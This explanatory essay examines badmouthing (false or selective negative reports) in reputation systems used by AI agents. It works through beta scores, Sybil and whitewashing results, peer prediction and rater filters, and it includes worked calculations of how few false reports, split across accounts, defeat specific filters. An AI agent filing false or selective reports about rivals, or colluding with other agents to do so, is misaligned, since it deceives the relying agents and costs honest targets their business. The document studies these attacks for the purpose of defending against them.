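# Badmouthing in reputation systems and how AI agents could damage rivals with false or selective reports

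## What badmouthing is and how a reputation score is made

Badmouthing means reporting that a party behaved worse than it did, in order to lower its standing and turn others away from it. Computer scientists use the word for an attack on a reputation system, which collects reports about past conduct and turns them into a score or record that others consult. The star ratings of online shops and the feedback pages of auction sites are familiar examples. People damaged each other's reputations long before software existed. Psychologists who study adolescents use the term relational aggression for harming someone through their relationships and standing, for example by rumour or exclusion.

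Badmouthing could also occur among AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans steps towards a goal, acts through software tools and adjusts to the results. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect companies' agents to deal increasingly with agents from other organisations, some of them unknown. An agent with no first-hand experience of a counterparty has to rely on reports from others, who may include the counterparty's competitors.

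### From a transaction to lost business

Suppose AI agents hire one another to translate contracts. A law firm's agent hires a translation agent and files a report on the job afterward. The law firm's agent is the rater and the translation agent is the target. The reputation system combines the new report with earlier ones by a fixed rule and publishes the result as the target's score. Later, a bank's agent needs a translator and looks up the score. The bank's agent is the relying agent. It treats the law firm's report as a witness report, which means a report from a third party rather than its own experience. If the score is too low, the bank's agent hires someone else and the target loses the fee.

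*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) described much the same loop for early internet commerce, with a central office that collects feedback and publishes ratings. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a working version for AI agents, which look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it and rate it afterwards. In one integration, with the coding agent Claude Code, a small language model reads each tool call and an excerpt of the result, then writes the rating itself. No person has to take part. Language models also act as buyers in the simulated markets of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), where they see sellers' ratings, choose products and are told to rate each purchase honestly as +1 or −1.

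A small drop in a product's rating could make AI shopping agents choose it much less often. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock online shop that showed eight products at a time, varied prices, ratings and positions at random, and recorded what three AI models chose. According to an equation fitted to those choices, if a model would pick a product 10% of the time, adding 0.1 to its average star rating raises that to 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 16.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.3% with GPT-4.1. By the same equation, if badmouthing lowered the rating by 0.1, the 10% would fall to about 6.4% with Claude, 6.1% with Gemini and 4.6% with GPT-4.1.

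A few one-star ratings can cause a drop of that size. Three of them lower a product's average from 4.6 stars to about 4.5 if it already had 100 ratings. The models tested were from 2025 and chose among toothpastes and staplers on a single page, with no further details to read, so the exact percentages may not carry over to agents that hire other agents. Still, there is experimental evidence for the last step in the path, in which a lower rating leads to lost sales.

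### The beta score

The rule in the middle of the path can be as simple as an average. Much of the research uses a rule that is nearly as simple, the beta score of Jøsang and Ismail. If a target has r good reports and s bad ones, then

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula comes from elementary statistics. Each transaction is modeled as a trial that turns out well with some unknown probability p, and every value of p between 0 and 1 is assumed to be equally likely at the start. After r good outcomes and s bad ones, p has a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. The score is the mean of that distribution, (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). A newcomer with no reports gets 1/2. Jøsang and Ismail give the example of seven good outcomes and one bad, which yields 8/10 = 0.8.

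A translation agent with 45 good reports and 5 bad ones has a score of 46/52 = 0.885. This is slightly below its plain share of good reports, 0.9, because the formula pulls every score towards 1/2, and pulls harder when there are few reports. If a rival adds one false bad report, the score falls to 46/53 = 0.868, a loss of less than 0.02. The same false report against a newcomer with no reports lowers the score from 1/2 to 1/3, about ten times the loss.

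Cairn uses a variant that softens this by mixing the beta score with the neutral value 1/2 according to how much evidence there is. One worst-possible rating then lowers a new entry's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. Old ratings also fade, with a half-life of three days. A slanderer therefore has to keep reporting, but an honest target also has to keep getting good ratings, since its good record fades at the same rate.

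Jøsang and Ismail make two assumptions in their 2002 paper, and most of the attacks below work by making one of them false. They combine reports by adding them up, so they assume that the reports are independent and nobody's opinion counts twice. They also assume that the system has authenticated every agent and that no agent can change its identity. They say they did not try to solve the identity problem.

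### Where the idea came from

The standard vocabulary goes back to Chrysanthos Dellarocas's 2000 paper on online marketplaces, *Immunizing Online Reputation Reporting Systems Against Unfair Ratings and Discriminatory Behavior*. He used "bad-mouthing" for a seller conspiring with buyers to give a competitor unfairly low ratings and drive it out of the market, and "ballot stuffing" for unfairly high ratings from friendly buyers. To counter bad-mouthing, he proposed that the marketplace hide traders' identities from each other so that buyers couldn't single out a seller.

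Ballot stuffing was already happening on eBay. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting there for $135,805. Two of them had built up good feedback records, partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other. The buyer grew suspicious just before paying.

By the end of the decade there were enough such schemes to sort. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (2009), distinguish five classes of attack:

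- self-promoting, in which attackers falsely raise their own reputation;
- whitewashing, in which they escape the consequences of a bad record, typically by re-entering under a new identity;
- slandering, in which they report false data to lower the reputation of others;
- orchestrated attacks, in which a group combines several of these and may swap roles over time;
- denial of service, in which they stop the system from working, or push a victim's reputation so low that it can no longer use the system.

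They call badmouthing "slandering" and describe the attackers as insiders with valid accounts. A slanderer doesn't break into the system, which processes its report as designed.

The survey also explains why slander is hard to design against. One slanderer usually has little effect, so several identities tend to work together. A designer can make the score less sensitive to negative reports, but then a party that does misbehave keeps its good reputation for longer. Refusing negative reports altogether would stop slander, but it would also leave honest participants with no way to warn anyone. Where a system gives more weight to raters with good reputations, an attacker can also slander those who complained about it so that their complaints count for less.

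The table sets out the terms, with an example of each from the imagined market in translation.

| Term | Meaning | Example among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Badmouthing | Reporting that a party behaved worse than it did, in order to lower its standing | A translation agent buys one small job from a competitor, receives correct work and rates it unusable. |
| Ballot stuffing | Reporting that a party behaved better than it did, in order to raise its standing | An owner's second agent buys trivial jobs from the first and rates sloppy work as flawless. |
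| Selective report | A report whose statements are all true but which leaves out facts favourable to the target | A client's agent mentions the one late delivery and omits the 39 punctual ones. |
| Collusion | Several raters coordinating their reports | The agents of four translation firms all give a fifth firm's agent the lowest rating in the same week. |
| Sybil identities | Many accounts that one party runs and that pass as independent raters | One operator registers 200 agents, and each of them files a complaint about the same competitor. |
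| Whitewashing | Dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one | An agent with a score of 0.2 closes its account and comes back under a new name with a newcomer's 0.5. |

Collusion and Sybil identities look alike from outside, since both produce a cluster of matching reports. Collusion takes more effort because colluders have to find and keep partners, while a Sybil attacker needs only more accounts. Whitewashing also helps slanderers, because a rater caught lying can return under a new identity with no record of the lie.

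### Four kinds of bad report

Most bad reports are not attacks. Suppose the law firm's agent reports that a translated contract had a wrong clause. If the clause was wrong, the report is an honest bad review, which the system needs. If the clause was right but the law firm's own file converter garbled it, the report is an honest mistake. If the clause was right and the rater had the correct text, the report is a lie. Each of these reports adds one to s in the beta score. Hoffman and colleagues similarly note that when a group slanders a single target but otherwise behaves well, an observer may be unable to tell the slander from deserved criticism.

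Selective reports are even harder to prevent. Suppose the law firm's agent buys 40 translations from a target nobody else has rated, and 39 are good and one is late. If the agent rates all 40, the target's beta score is 40/42 = 0.952. If it files only the complaint, the score is 1/3, even though the complaint is true. Hoffman and colleagues describe a common defence, which is to accept a report only with proof that a transaction took place. That doesn't block this complaint, because the late delivery was a real transaction. Their definition of slandering requires false data, so it doesn't cover this case, though the target loses as much business as it would from a false report.

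Words like "lie" are difficult to apply to software. Badmouthing, as defined here, has a purpose, and it is not obvious what it means for a language model to have one. Reid and colleagues use words such as "colluding" for a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without claiming human-like intent, which is a sensible way to read the terms here. In many cases the purpose will be a person's, such as an owner who instructs an agent to disparage a competitor.

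### Numbers and free text

AI agents can report on each other through numerical ratings in a registry or through free text in messages, reviews or posts. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, examined the ERC-8004 registries on public blockchains, which record a signed number and two short tags for each piece of feedback. In the free-text experiments in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an agent that witnesses another's action broadcasts a message about it to the whole group.

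The beta score applies only to numerical ratings, and anyone who knows the formula can work out the most that one false report can change the score. No such formula exists for free text, because its effect depends on how the relying agent's language model interprets it. A single detailed accusation might outweigh 50 good ratings or have no effect. Free text also suits selective reports best, since a paragraph can describe one failure at length and leave out the rest of the agent's record.

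Cairn uses both channels. Each rating has a number between 0 and 1 and an optional written rationale. Agents can search the rationales to find a tool for a given task. Chard and colleagues tested this search on 894 queries drawn from the service's live records. The top five results included the right entry 65% of the time overall. For entries with mostly negative reports, the figure was 34%, compared with 72% for the rest, because complaints resemble a description of the task less closely than success stories do. The researchers worry, reasonably, that agents will miss warnings. They do not mention that a target with many false written complaints may also stop appearing in searches and lose work from agents that never read the complaints.

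Cairn also produces a short written profile of each entry that has at least three reports. Software rejects the profile unless its highlights cite reports that exist. This check catches invented sources, but it does not detect invented contents in a real report.

Dellarocas was thinking of human buyers and sellers, and the mathematics that followed mostly concerns numerical reports. The evidence needs to show whether this older work correctly describes how AI agents in a shared marketplace could harm their rivals. It does only if false or selective reports about an agent can reach the agents that choose whom to hire and change their choices, using few enough resources to make the attack worthwhile. The evidence also needs to show whether agents produce such reports only when told to, and whether free text, which the formulas leave out, does more damage than the scores.

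## What the mathematics says about false reports

A rival will attack a reputation score only if it gains more from the attack than it spends. With a rule as simple as the beta score, anyone can calculate how many reports the attack would take.

### The price of overtaking a rival

Seller A has 45 good reports and 5 bad ones. Its rival B has 40 good and 10 bad. Their beta scores are 46/52 = 0.885 and 41/52 = 0.788. B wants to rank above A.

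Suppose B adds x false bad reports about A. A's score becomes 46/(52 + x), and B is ahead when

46/(52 + x) < 41/52

46 × 52 < 41 × (52 + x)

260 < 41x

So x must be more than 6.3, and seven false reports are enough. They leave A with 46/59 = 0.780.

Suppose instead that B gets y of A's good reports withheld. Then B needs

(46 − y)/(52 − y) < 41/52

260 < 11y

which takes 24 missing reports and leaves A with 22/28 = 0.786.

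If B leaves A alone and files z false good reports about itself, it needs

(41 + z)/(52 + z) > 46/52

6z > 260

which takes 44. B then has 85/96 = 0.8854, just above A's 0.8846.

Badmouthing is effective here because A's score is high. When a seller with N reports has a score of v, one more bad report lowers the score by v/(N + 3), and one more good report raises it by (1 − v)/(N + 3). A false complaint lowers A's score by 0.017, while a false compliment raises B's by only 0.004. Withholding one of A's good reports keeps A's score about 0.002 lower than it would have been. If both sellers had scores well below 1/2, falsely praising B would have a larger effect than badmouthing A.

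The number of false complaints needed also depends on the length of the record. If both sellers had ten times as many reports in the same proportions, B would need 63 false complaints instead of seven. With a fifth of the original number of reports, two would be enough.

A selective rater does more harm by filing complaints than by withholding praise. Withholding is also hard to arrange, because B cannot delete reports that other clients have filed. B would have to be A's client in 24 of the 45 good transactions, or persuade the clients in those transactions to stay silent.

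### More than two sellers

If several sellers are at A's level, B needs seven false reports against each of them, but the same 44 compliments lift B above all of them at once. Badmouthing six such rivals takes 42 reports, slightly fewer than the 44 needed for self-praise, while badmouthing seven takes 49.

B can sometimes file fewer reports by combining false complaints about rivals with false compliments about itself than by using either alone. With seven rivals, for example, B can file two complaints about each and 23 compliments about itself, for a total of 37 reports. Some such mixture requires the fewest reports when there are three to eleven rivals. With thirteen or more, B needs the fewest reports if it only praises itself.

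Another drawback for B is that badmouthing A also helps every other seller. If seller C has a score of 0.85, B's seven reports about A put C in first place. Even if B ranks just behind A, the buyers who leave A may not all go to B. If they divide evenly among ten remaining sellers, B bears the whole cost of the attack and gets a tenth of the business A loses. Each seller would rather have a competitor file the false reports. Badmouthing should therefore occur mostly in markets with two or three close rivals, among colluding sellers who share the cost, or where false reports cost almost nothing.

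### Means, medians and thresholds

A designer could replace the beta score with a rule that resists false reports better. Statisticians compare rules by their breakdown point, the smallest share of false reports that can move a score to any value the attacker chooses. The median does better than the mean in the textbook case, where ratings can be any number. One extreme rating can move a mean to any value, while an attacker needs about half of the ratings to do the same to a median.

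The comparison between the mean and the median changes when ratings must lie between 0 and 1. If a share e of the ratings are false zeros, an honest mean of m becomes (1 − e)m, which reaches 0 only when no honest ratings are left. By the formal definition, the bounded mean therefore has a breakdown point of 1, while the median's is still about 1/2.

The mean is less safe than that suggests, because an attacker only needs to push a rival down one place in the ranking, not choose its score freely. Suppose 50 honest clients have given a seller ratings spread evenly from 0.80 to 1.00, and an attacker adds ratings of zero.

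| False zeros added | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 51 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

The attacker needs three ratings of zero to push this seller below a competitor at 0.85 if the marketplace uses the mean, and 25 if it uses the median. The median works much better as long as the liars are a minority. Once they outnumber the honest raters, the median fails completely, while the mean still partly reflects the honest ratings.

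The median also fails to reflect honest reports from a minority of clients. A seller that cheats two clients in five can have the same median as one that cheats nobody. When reports are only good or bad, the median is nearly useless, since A and B both have a median of "good".

A marketplace can also ignore complaints up to a threshold. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed such a rule for simulated markets in which language models write the sellers' product listings. The platform cannot check the listings and sees only the rate of complaints, D. It lowers the seller's reputation r, a number between 0 and 1, by

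c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where c sets the general severity. The threshold τ, about 0.075 in their setting, forgives the complaints that satisfied buyers make by mistake. The factor λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty heavier for sellers with good reputations, because buyers scrutinise those sellers less and fewer of their lies lead to complaints.

False complaints in this model are accidental, but a rival could file them deliberately. If a seller's usual complaint rate is 5%, an extra two percentage points of false complaints would have no effect. An extra five points would push the rate past the threshold, and a seller with a perfect reputation would then lose 64% more than one with a reputation of 0.5.

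### No symmetric score is safe from fake accounts

Needing seven false reports is a real obstacle if B has to find seven willing clients of A, but not if B can open seven accounts. John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, whose abstract the wiki Open Measure reproduces, concluded that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions".

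Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, asked whether a better scoring rule could make the extra accounts useless. They modeled the reports as a fixed network in which an arrow from one agent to another, with a number attached, records how much the one trusts the other. A reputation function turns the network into scores. They proved that no symmetric, nontrivial reputation function is Sybil-proof. The result depends on what these words mean:

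- "Symmetric" means that the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows, so that relabelling the agents changes nothing. Traupman gives this definition.
- "Nontrivial" means that the function does not simply give every agent the same constant score.
- "Sybil-proof", for rankings, means that an agent ranked below another cannot catch up with it by adding accounts, whether under its own name or under one of the new ones.
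- The attacker may add any number of accounts and draw any arrows from them and from itself, but it cannot touch the arrows that other agents draw.

Tang (2008), in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, sketches the proof. Suppose the attacker ranks below seller V. It builds a duplicate of the entire network out of Sybils, with a copy of every agent except itself, and places itself where the two halves join. Swapping every agent with its copy now leaves the network exactly as it was. A symmetric function must therefore give V and V's copy the same score. The attacker owns the copy, so one of its accounts has drawn level with an agent that used to rank above it. (Tang uses "symmetric" for systems in which everyone sees the same score for a given agent. The proof needs the relabelling property.)

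An attacker rarely needs to copy a whole network. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Loiseau (2016), gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which the impossibility holds even if the attacker can add only one account, provided that it can divide the trust it receives from others between its accounts. The slides draw on the survey chapter *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* by Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011).

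The beta score is symmetric, since every report counts the same whoever files it. But the theorem is about attackers who raise their own reputations. Another result in Loiseau's slides is closer to badmouthing and doesn't involve Sybils. A reputation function is monotonic if an additional incoming arrow never lowers an agent's rank. Under any function that is both monotonic and symmetric, an agent can sometimes improve its rank by misreporting its trust in others. PageRank, the method that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages, is one such function.

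### Scores that start from someone trusted

Designers can avoid both results by giving up symmetry and letting the scores depend on who is asking or on a fixed set of trusted agents.

One such method treats trust like water in pipes and scores an agent by the largest flow that can reach it from the relying agent. An attacker can't raise its own score by adding accounts, but it may be able to lower someone else's. Suppose the relying agent trusts A directly with weight 1 and B with weight 2, and B trusts A with weight 2. A's score is 3 and B's is 2. If B withdraws its endorsement, without saying anything false about A's work, A's score falls to 1 and B is ahead.

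Loiseau therefore lists this "max-flow" method as safe against self-inflation but not against changes in rank. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, call it safe in both respects, arguing that no Sybil can get a higher score than its owner. The example shows why that isn't enough once the owner can also cut links to its rivals. Stannat and colleagues do point out a different weakness, which is that an attacker can collect services through any number of Sybils, even though each one's score may be modest.

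A stricter method, PathRank, scores agents by the length of the shortest chain of trust from the relying agent. If A is closer than B, the shortest chain to A cannot pass through B, because it would have to reach B first and then go further. B therefore can't use false reports to lower the score of anyone who ranks above it. However, PathRank ignores most of the available evidence, because only the shortest chain to an agent affects its score. Tang's thesis examines this trade-off between resisting manipulation and using the available information, and notes the extreme case of a system that gives everyone the same score, which is impossible to manipulate but provides no information about whom to trust.

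Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, consider Cheng and Friedman's requirement very strong because it allows no improvement in rank. They limit the damage instead. In their model, a reader starts at some agent, follows endorsements at random, and at every step has a 15% chance of giving up and starting again. An agent's reputation is the probability that the reader reaches it before giving up. Agent B's influence on agent A is the probability that the reader reaches B and then A before giving up.

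B can lower A's reputation by at most the amount that B's influence contributes to it. If A's reputation is 0.10 and B's influence accounts for 0.02 of it, B can push A as low as 0.08. Hopcroft and Sheldon also prove that B can never overtake an agent with at least twice its reputation by changing its own endorsements. B can catch at most 13 of the agents that are at least 50% more reputable than it is.

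Sybils weaken these limits if the reader might start at one of them. In that case, an attacker with enough Sybils can drive everyone else's reputation to zero. If the reader starts only at known, trusted agents, Sybils don't help the attacker.

Other researchers also limit attacks that they cannot rule out. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, by Tran, Min and colleagues, describes SumUp, a system that collects votes along a network of trust links. With high probability, attackers can cast no more false votes than they have links to honest users. If B had a thousand accounts with only one such link between them, B could probably cast at most one false vote. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) bound the gain from Sybils in a system without a central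 authority and study what a designer must give up in exchange.

The max-flow, PathRank and random-reader methods count only endorsements, so the worst a slanderer can do is withhold praise. An honest client with a complaint can also only withhold praise.

### Cheap pseudonyms

The proofs about Sybils concern a network at one moment. Over time, agents can also whitewash a bad record by changing names. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much this freedom harms a community.

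In the model, a large population of players pairs off at random in every period. If both partners cooperate, each gets 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. In every period a share α of the players leaves, and an equal number of newcomers replaces them. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous period. Nobody then has a reason to cheat, and the average payoff is 1. If players can change names freely, this strategy fails, because a player can cheat, take a new name and receive the cooperation that newcomers get.

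Players could instead threaten to punish the whole community after any cheating. But in a large population, someone cheats by mistake or for fun in almost every period, and a single such act would end all cooperation. The workable solution is to impose dues on newcomers, who must cooperate with established players even though those players cheat them some of the time. These losses are large enough that nobody wants to start over as a newcomer.

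Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does appreciably better than this. For α below 0.3, in a large population where errors are rare, the highest average payoff is

1 − α/(2 − α)

With a turnover of 10% per period, that is 0.947. The loss comes to about half a unit per player over a lifetime, and newcomers who have done nothing wrong bear most of it.

Friedman and Resnick's model assumes that the public history is accurate. They explicitly set aside whether players report truthfully, so they proved nothing about badmouthing itself. But their reasoning also applies to raters. If a proven liar can return as a new rater, a reputation system has to give new raters little weight. That would limit the damage from B's seven new accounts, but it would also discount a genuine complaint from a new client.

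If agents can change names freely, the target of false reports can also escape a bad score by taking a new name. Once 41 false complaints have brought A's beta score below 1/2, A would do better to come back as a newcomer with a score of exactly 1/2. This limits the harm from slander to the harm of being treated as a newcomer, but in the model newcomers have to be treated badly.

One remedy Friedman and Resnick considered is an entry fee for each name. This works if everyone values money equally, but not if some players are much richer than others. In their example, wealthy players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. Cheating once gains a player 1 unit, so the fee must be more than 100 to deter the wealthy. A poor player can expect at most 10 units from a lifetime of honest play, so will not join. Fees meant to deter slander have the same problem. A fee of $100 per account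 might keep out a small honest business, while a company that expected to gain $10,000 from a rival's fall would pay $700 for seven accounts.

The other remedy is to limit each person to one pseudonym per community. An intermediary checks the applicant's true identity and signs the pseudonym without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other participants can then verify that the pseudonym is genuine, but the intermediary doesn't know whose it is. In the model, this restores full cooperation and keeps participants' identities private. It requires an intermediary that can tell people apart, so Douceur's point about central authority still applies.

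### Which liars do the most damage

In the false reports considered so far, every liar calls the target bad. Wang (2017), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Trust Systems*, argues that testing defences only against familiar attacks like this doesn't show how well the defences would hold up against worse ones. Wang measures an attack by how much information the reports still give about the truth, so the strongest attack is the one that leaves the least information.

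A small calculation shows why constant lying may not be the strongest attack. Suppose that half of all sellers are good and half are bad, and that every rater knows whether the seller it dealt with was good or bad. A relying agent reads one report. It knows what share of raters is honest and how the others behave, but not whether an honest rater wrote the report. The table gives the report's information in bits, from zero, where the agent learns nothing about the seller, to one, where it learns for certain whether the seller is good or bad.

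| What the dishonest raters do | 80% of raters honest | 30% of raters honest |
|---|---|---|
| Always report "bad" | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Always report the opposite of the truth | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Report the opposite five times in seven, otherwise the truth | 0.41 | 0.00 |

Raters who always report "bad" leave the most information in both columns, because a report of "good" must come from an honest rater. When 70% of raters always report the opposite of the truth, the relying agent can do fairly well by believing the opposite of each report. But if those raters tell the truth two times in seven, exactly half of all reports are wrong, and the agent can learn nothing from them.

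So when honest raters are a minority, the most damaging raters mix truth with lies. When honest raters are the majority, as in the 80% column, constant lying does the most damage, but only if the liars also praise bad sellers.

Wang extends the analysis to colluding raters and to raters who change their behaviour over time, and finds that the attacks researchers usually study are far weaker than the worst ones. The thesis also covers honest raters who have different tastes. Asking raters to score separate features of a product can make a system less robust. Grouping raters into clusters makes a system more robust, and finer clusters help more. The finest possible clustering tracks each rater individually.

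This measure suits a relying agent that learns how raters behave and interprets their reports accordingly. The beta score treats every report as true, so a rival can lower A's score most by reporting "bad" every time. If the reports about A become worthless, A loses its lead over B but doesn't fall behind. That may be enough for a rival who is behind, though seven false "bad" reports would help it more.

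### Paying raters for honest reports

Every defence so far takes the false reports as given. A marketplace could instead pay raters in a way that makes honesty their best choice. This is easy when a report can later be checked against the facts, as a weather forecast can, but usually nobody learns whether a translation was as bad as a client said. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, in which the marketplace uses each rater's report to predict what another rater will say and pays the first rater according to how accurate the prediction was.

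In an example from Loiseau's slides, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Clients have a good experience 85% of the time with a high-quality product and 45% of the time with a low-quality one. Everyone knows these numbers. Clients report "good" or "bad", and the marketplace compares each report with that of one other client.

Paying clients for matching reports doesn't work, because a client with a bad experience earns more on average by reporting "good". By Bayes' rule, that client should still think there is a 53.6% chance that the other client's experience was good.

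Peer prediction pays for a good forecast instead. If a client reports "good", the marketplace infers that the other client will report "good" with probability 71.2%. If the client reports "bad", it infers 53.6%. It then pays the logarithm of the probability that its forecast gave to what the other client actually reported. (Logarithms of probabilities are negative, but the marketplace can add a constant.) These are the expected payments if the other client is honest:

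| Client's experience | Reports "good" | Reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.601 | −0.665 |
| Bad | −0.760 | −0.691 |

The honest report pays more in both rows. A client that expects others to be honest therefore does best by being honest too, which makes honesty an equilibrium.

Besides the honest equilibrium, Loiseau notes two others, in which all clients report "good" or all report "bad" whatever happened to them. If everyone else reports "bad", a client who does the same gets −0.767, while one who reports "good" gets −1.243. A ring of slanderers that supplies all the reports about a target is therefore stable, since no member gains by switching to "good". Loiseau considers these equilibria less likely than the honest one. That seems too optimistic for the all-good equilibrium, where everyone gets −0.340, compared with an average of −0.632 for honest reporting. Clients get less when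 they all report "bad" than when they all report honestly, so the ring would need some other reason to start.

B has such a reason, since it profits if A's reputation falls. After a good experience, lying costs a client only 0.065 units. If B's agent stands to gain $100 in other business from each false complaint about A, the marketplace has to scale up the payments until 0.065 units is worth more than $100, which makes one unit worth about $1,550. If the marketplace can't fine raters, so that the lowest payment is zero, it has to pay an honest client about $945 per report on average. Few marketplaces could afford that, and the marketplace would also have to know how much B expects to gain.

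In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a scheme that fixes the problem of uninformative equilibria when raters each report on several items. It rewards two raters for agreeing about the same item and penalizes them for giving matching reports on different items. Raters who always report "bad" match just as often in both cases, so they earn nothing. With the numbers in Loiseau's example, honest raters match 62.5% of the time on the same item and 54.5% of the time on different ones, so they earn a positive reward on average. The marketplace also doesn't need to know the probabilities in advance.

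The payment does not remove what a rater gains from a competitor's fall, so the rater will still lie whenever that gain is larger than the payment it gives up. The payment also doesn't help if B's own accounts are compared with one another. B can arrange in advance for them to praise some sellers and condemn others, and so collect the reward for agreement without having dealt with any of those sellers.

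## Simulated markets in which some raters lie

Once buyers learn which raters to believe, the effect of a false report depends on who has dealt with whom, and in what order. This makes the effect impractical to calculate, so researchers have mostly tested defences in simulated markets.

In a typical study, a program simulates a few dozen buyers and sellers. The researcher decides in advance which sellers cheat and what share of the buyers lie. On each simulated day, the buyers choose sellers, find out whether they got what they paid for, and report "good" or "bad". Honest buyers use the defence being tested to interpret the reports. After two or three simulated months, the researcher, who knows which buyers lied, measures how many liars the defence caught, how wrong its scores were, or how much money the honest buyers lost. Most simulated liars both badmouth good sellers and praise bad ones,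 so the results seldom show the effect of badmouthing alone.

### Dropping raters who disagree with the rest

In 2004 Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added a filter to the beta score. Zhang (2011), in *Extensive Experimental Validation of a Personalized Approach for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, describes how it works:

1. Compute the seller's beta score from all the reports.
2. For each rater, take only that rater's reports about the seller and find the beta distribution they imply. Cut off the lowest 1% and the highest 1%.
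3. If the seller's overall score lies outside the range that remains, drop all of that rater's reports.
4. Recompute the score and repeat until the filter drops nobody else.

A rater who has given a seller seven good reports and one bad one has a range of about 0.45 to 0.98. If the seller's overall score is 0.3, the filter treats this rater's reports as unfairly high.

The filter relies on most reports being honest. It is also much stricter with one rater who files many reports than with many raters who file one each. Seller A from the earlier example has 45 good reports and 5 bad ones, and its rival B needs seven false complaints to overtake it. If B files all seven from one account, that account's range ends at 0.44, far below A's score of 0.78, so the filter drops the account. If B uses seven accounts, each has a range of 0.005 to 0.90, which includes A's score, so the filter keeps them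 all.

The filter can even help the attacker. Suppose that 30 of A's good reports came from one loyal client and that every other client filed a single report. Two false complaints from separate accounts lower A's score from 0.885 to 0.852. That is below 0.862, where the loyal client's range starts, so the filter drops all 30 of that client's reports. A is left with 15 good reports and 7 bad ones, for a score of 0.667. B, at 0.788, now ranks above A after two lies instead of seven.

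Zhang found a similar fault in simulation. When a seller had 500 good reports and no bad ones, the filter dropped honest raters who had filed only one, two or three good reports, because such short records don't support a score so close to 1. If half the raters lie, an honest seller's score settles near 0.5. That score fits neither the honest raters' reports nor the liars', so the filter eventually drops nearly everyone.

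### Discounting raters who were wrong before

A rater who disagrees with the majority may be right, so Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, proposed judging raters by how accurate their past reports were. They were writing about software agents owned by different organisations, and they noted that a rater may understate the performance of a target it competes with.

Under TRAVOS, a relying agent first computes a beta score from its own dealings with the target, along with the probability that the target's true success rate lies within a chosen margin of that score. If the probability is high enough, the agent doesn't ask anyone else, so badmouthing cannot influence agents with plenty of first-hand experience.

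Otherwise the agent collects reports and checks each rater's history. In an example from Zhang, a rater reports seven good outcomes and one bad, which gives a score of 0.8, in the upper half of the scale. The agent looks for earlier occasions when this rater's reports fell in the upper half, and finds that its own three dealings on those occasions all went well. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true rate was above one half is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94, so the agent gives the new report nearly full weight. If the rater had instead given low scores to sellers who then served the agent well three times out of three, the probability that its low reports were right would be only 0.06, and the agent would almost ignore the rater's next complaint.

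To discover that a complaint is false, a buyer has to deal with the seller it was about, but a buyer who believes the complaint stays away. False praise is easier to discover because a buyer who believes it makes a purchase and is disappointed. TRAVOS should therefore detect raters who give false praise sooner than raters who make false complaints, unless buyers sometimes try sellers with bad reports.

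TRAVOS also assumes that sellers behave consistently. If a good seller turns bad, an honest recommendation from before the change looks like a lie. When Zhang's simulated sellers were honest at first and cheated later, TRAVOS became hardly better than chance at picking out the lying raters.

### Combining private and public evidence

A new buyer has no history with any rater, so TRAVOS can't help it much. Zhang and Cohen (2008), in *Evaluating the trustworthiness of advice about seller agents in e-marketplaces*, proposed a "personalised" approach that falls back on public evidence in such cases.

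For the private part of a rater's reputation, the buyer compares its own reports with the rater's reports about the same sellers in the same short period. If m of n pairs match, the private part is (m + 1)/(n + 2). The public part uses the same formula, but counts how often the rater agreed with the majority. The buyer takes a weighted average of the two parts. In Zhang's later version, the private part gets a weight of n/N, up to 1, where N is the number of pairs the buyer needs for a reliable estimate. By a standard statistical bound, N is 47 if the buyer wants to be 95% sure that the estimate is within 0.2 of the truth.

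A new buyer therefore depends mostly on the majority. Suppose it has compared ten pairs of reports with a rater's and only two matched. The private reputation is 3/12 = 0.25. If most other raters tell the same lies, the rater may have agreed with the majority in 27 of its 30 reports, which gives a public reputation of 28/32 = 0.875. The combined figure is

(10/47) × 0.25 + (37/47) × 0.875 = 0.74

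The buyer has contradicted this rater in eight of ten comparisons but still trusts it. After 47 comparisons, the public part would no longer count.

The approach also counts only a rater's most recent report about a seller in each period, so a slanderer gains nothing by repeating a complaint 100 times in an hour from one account.

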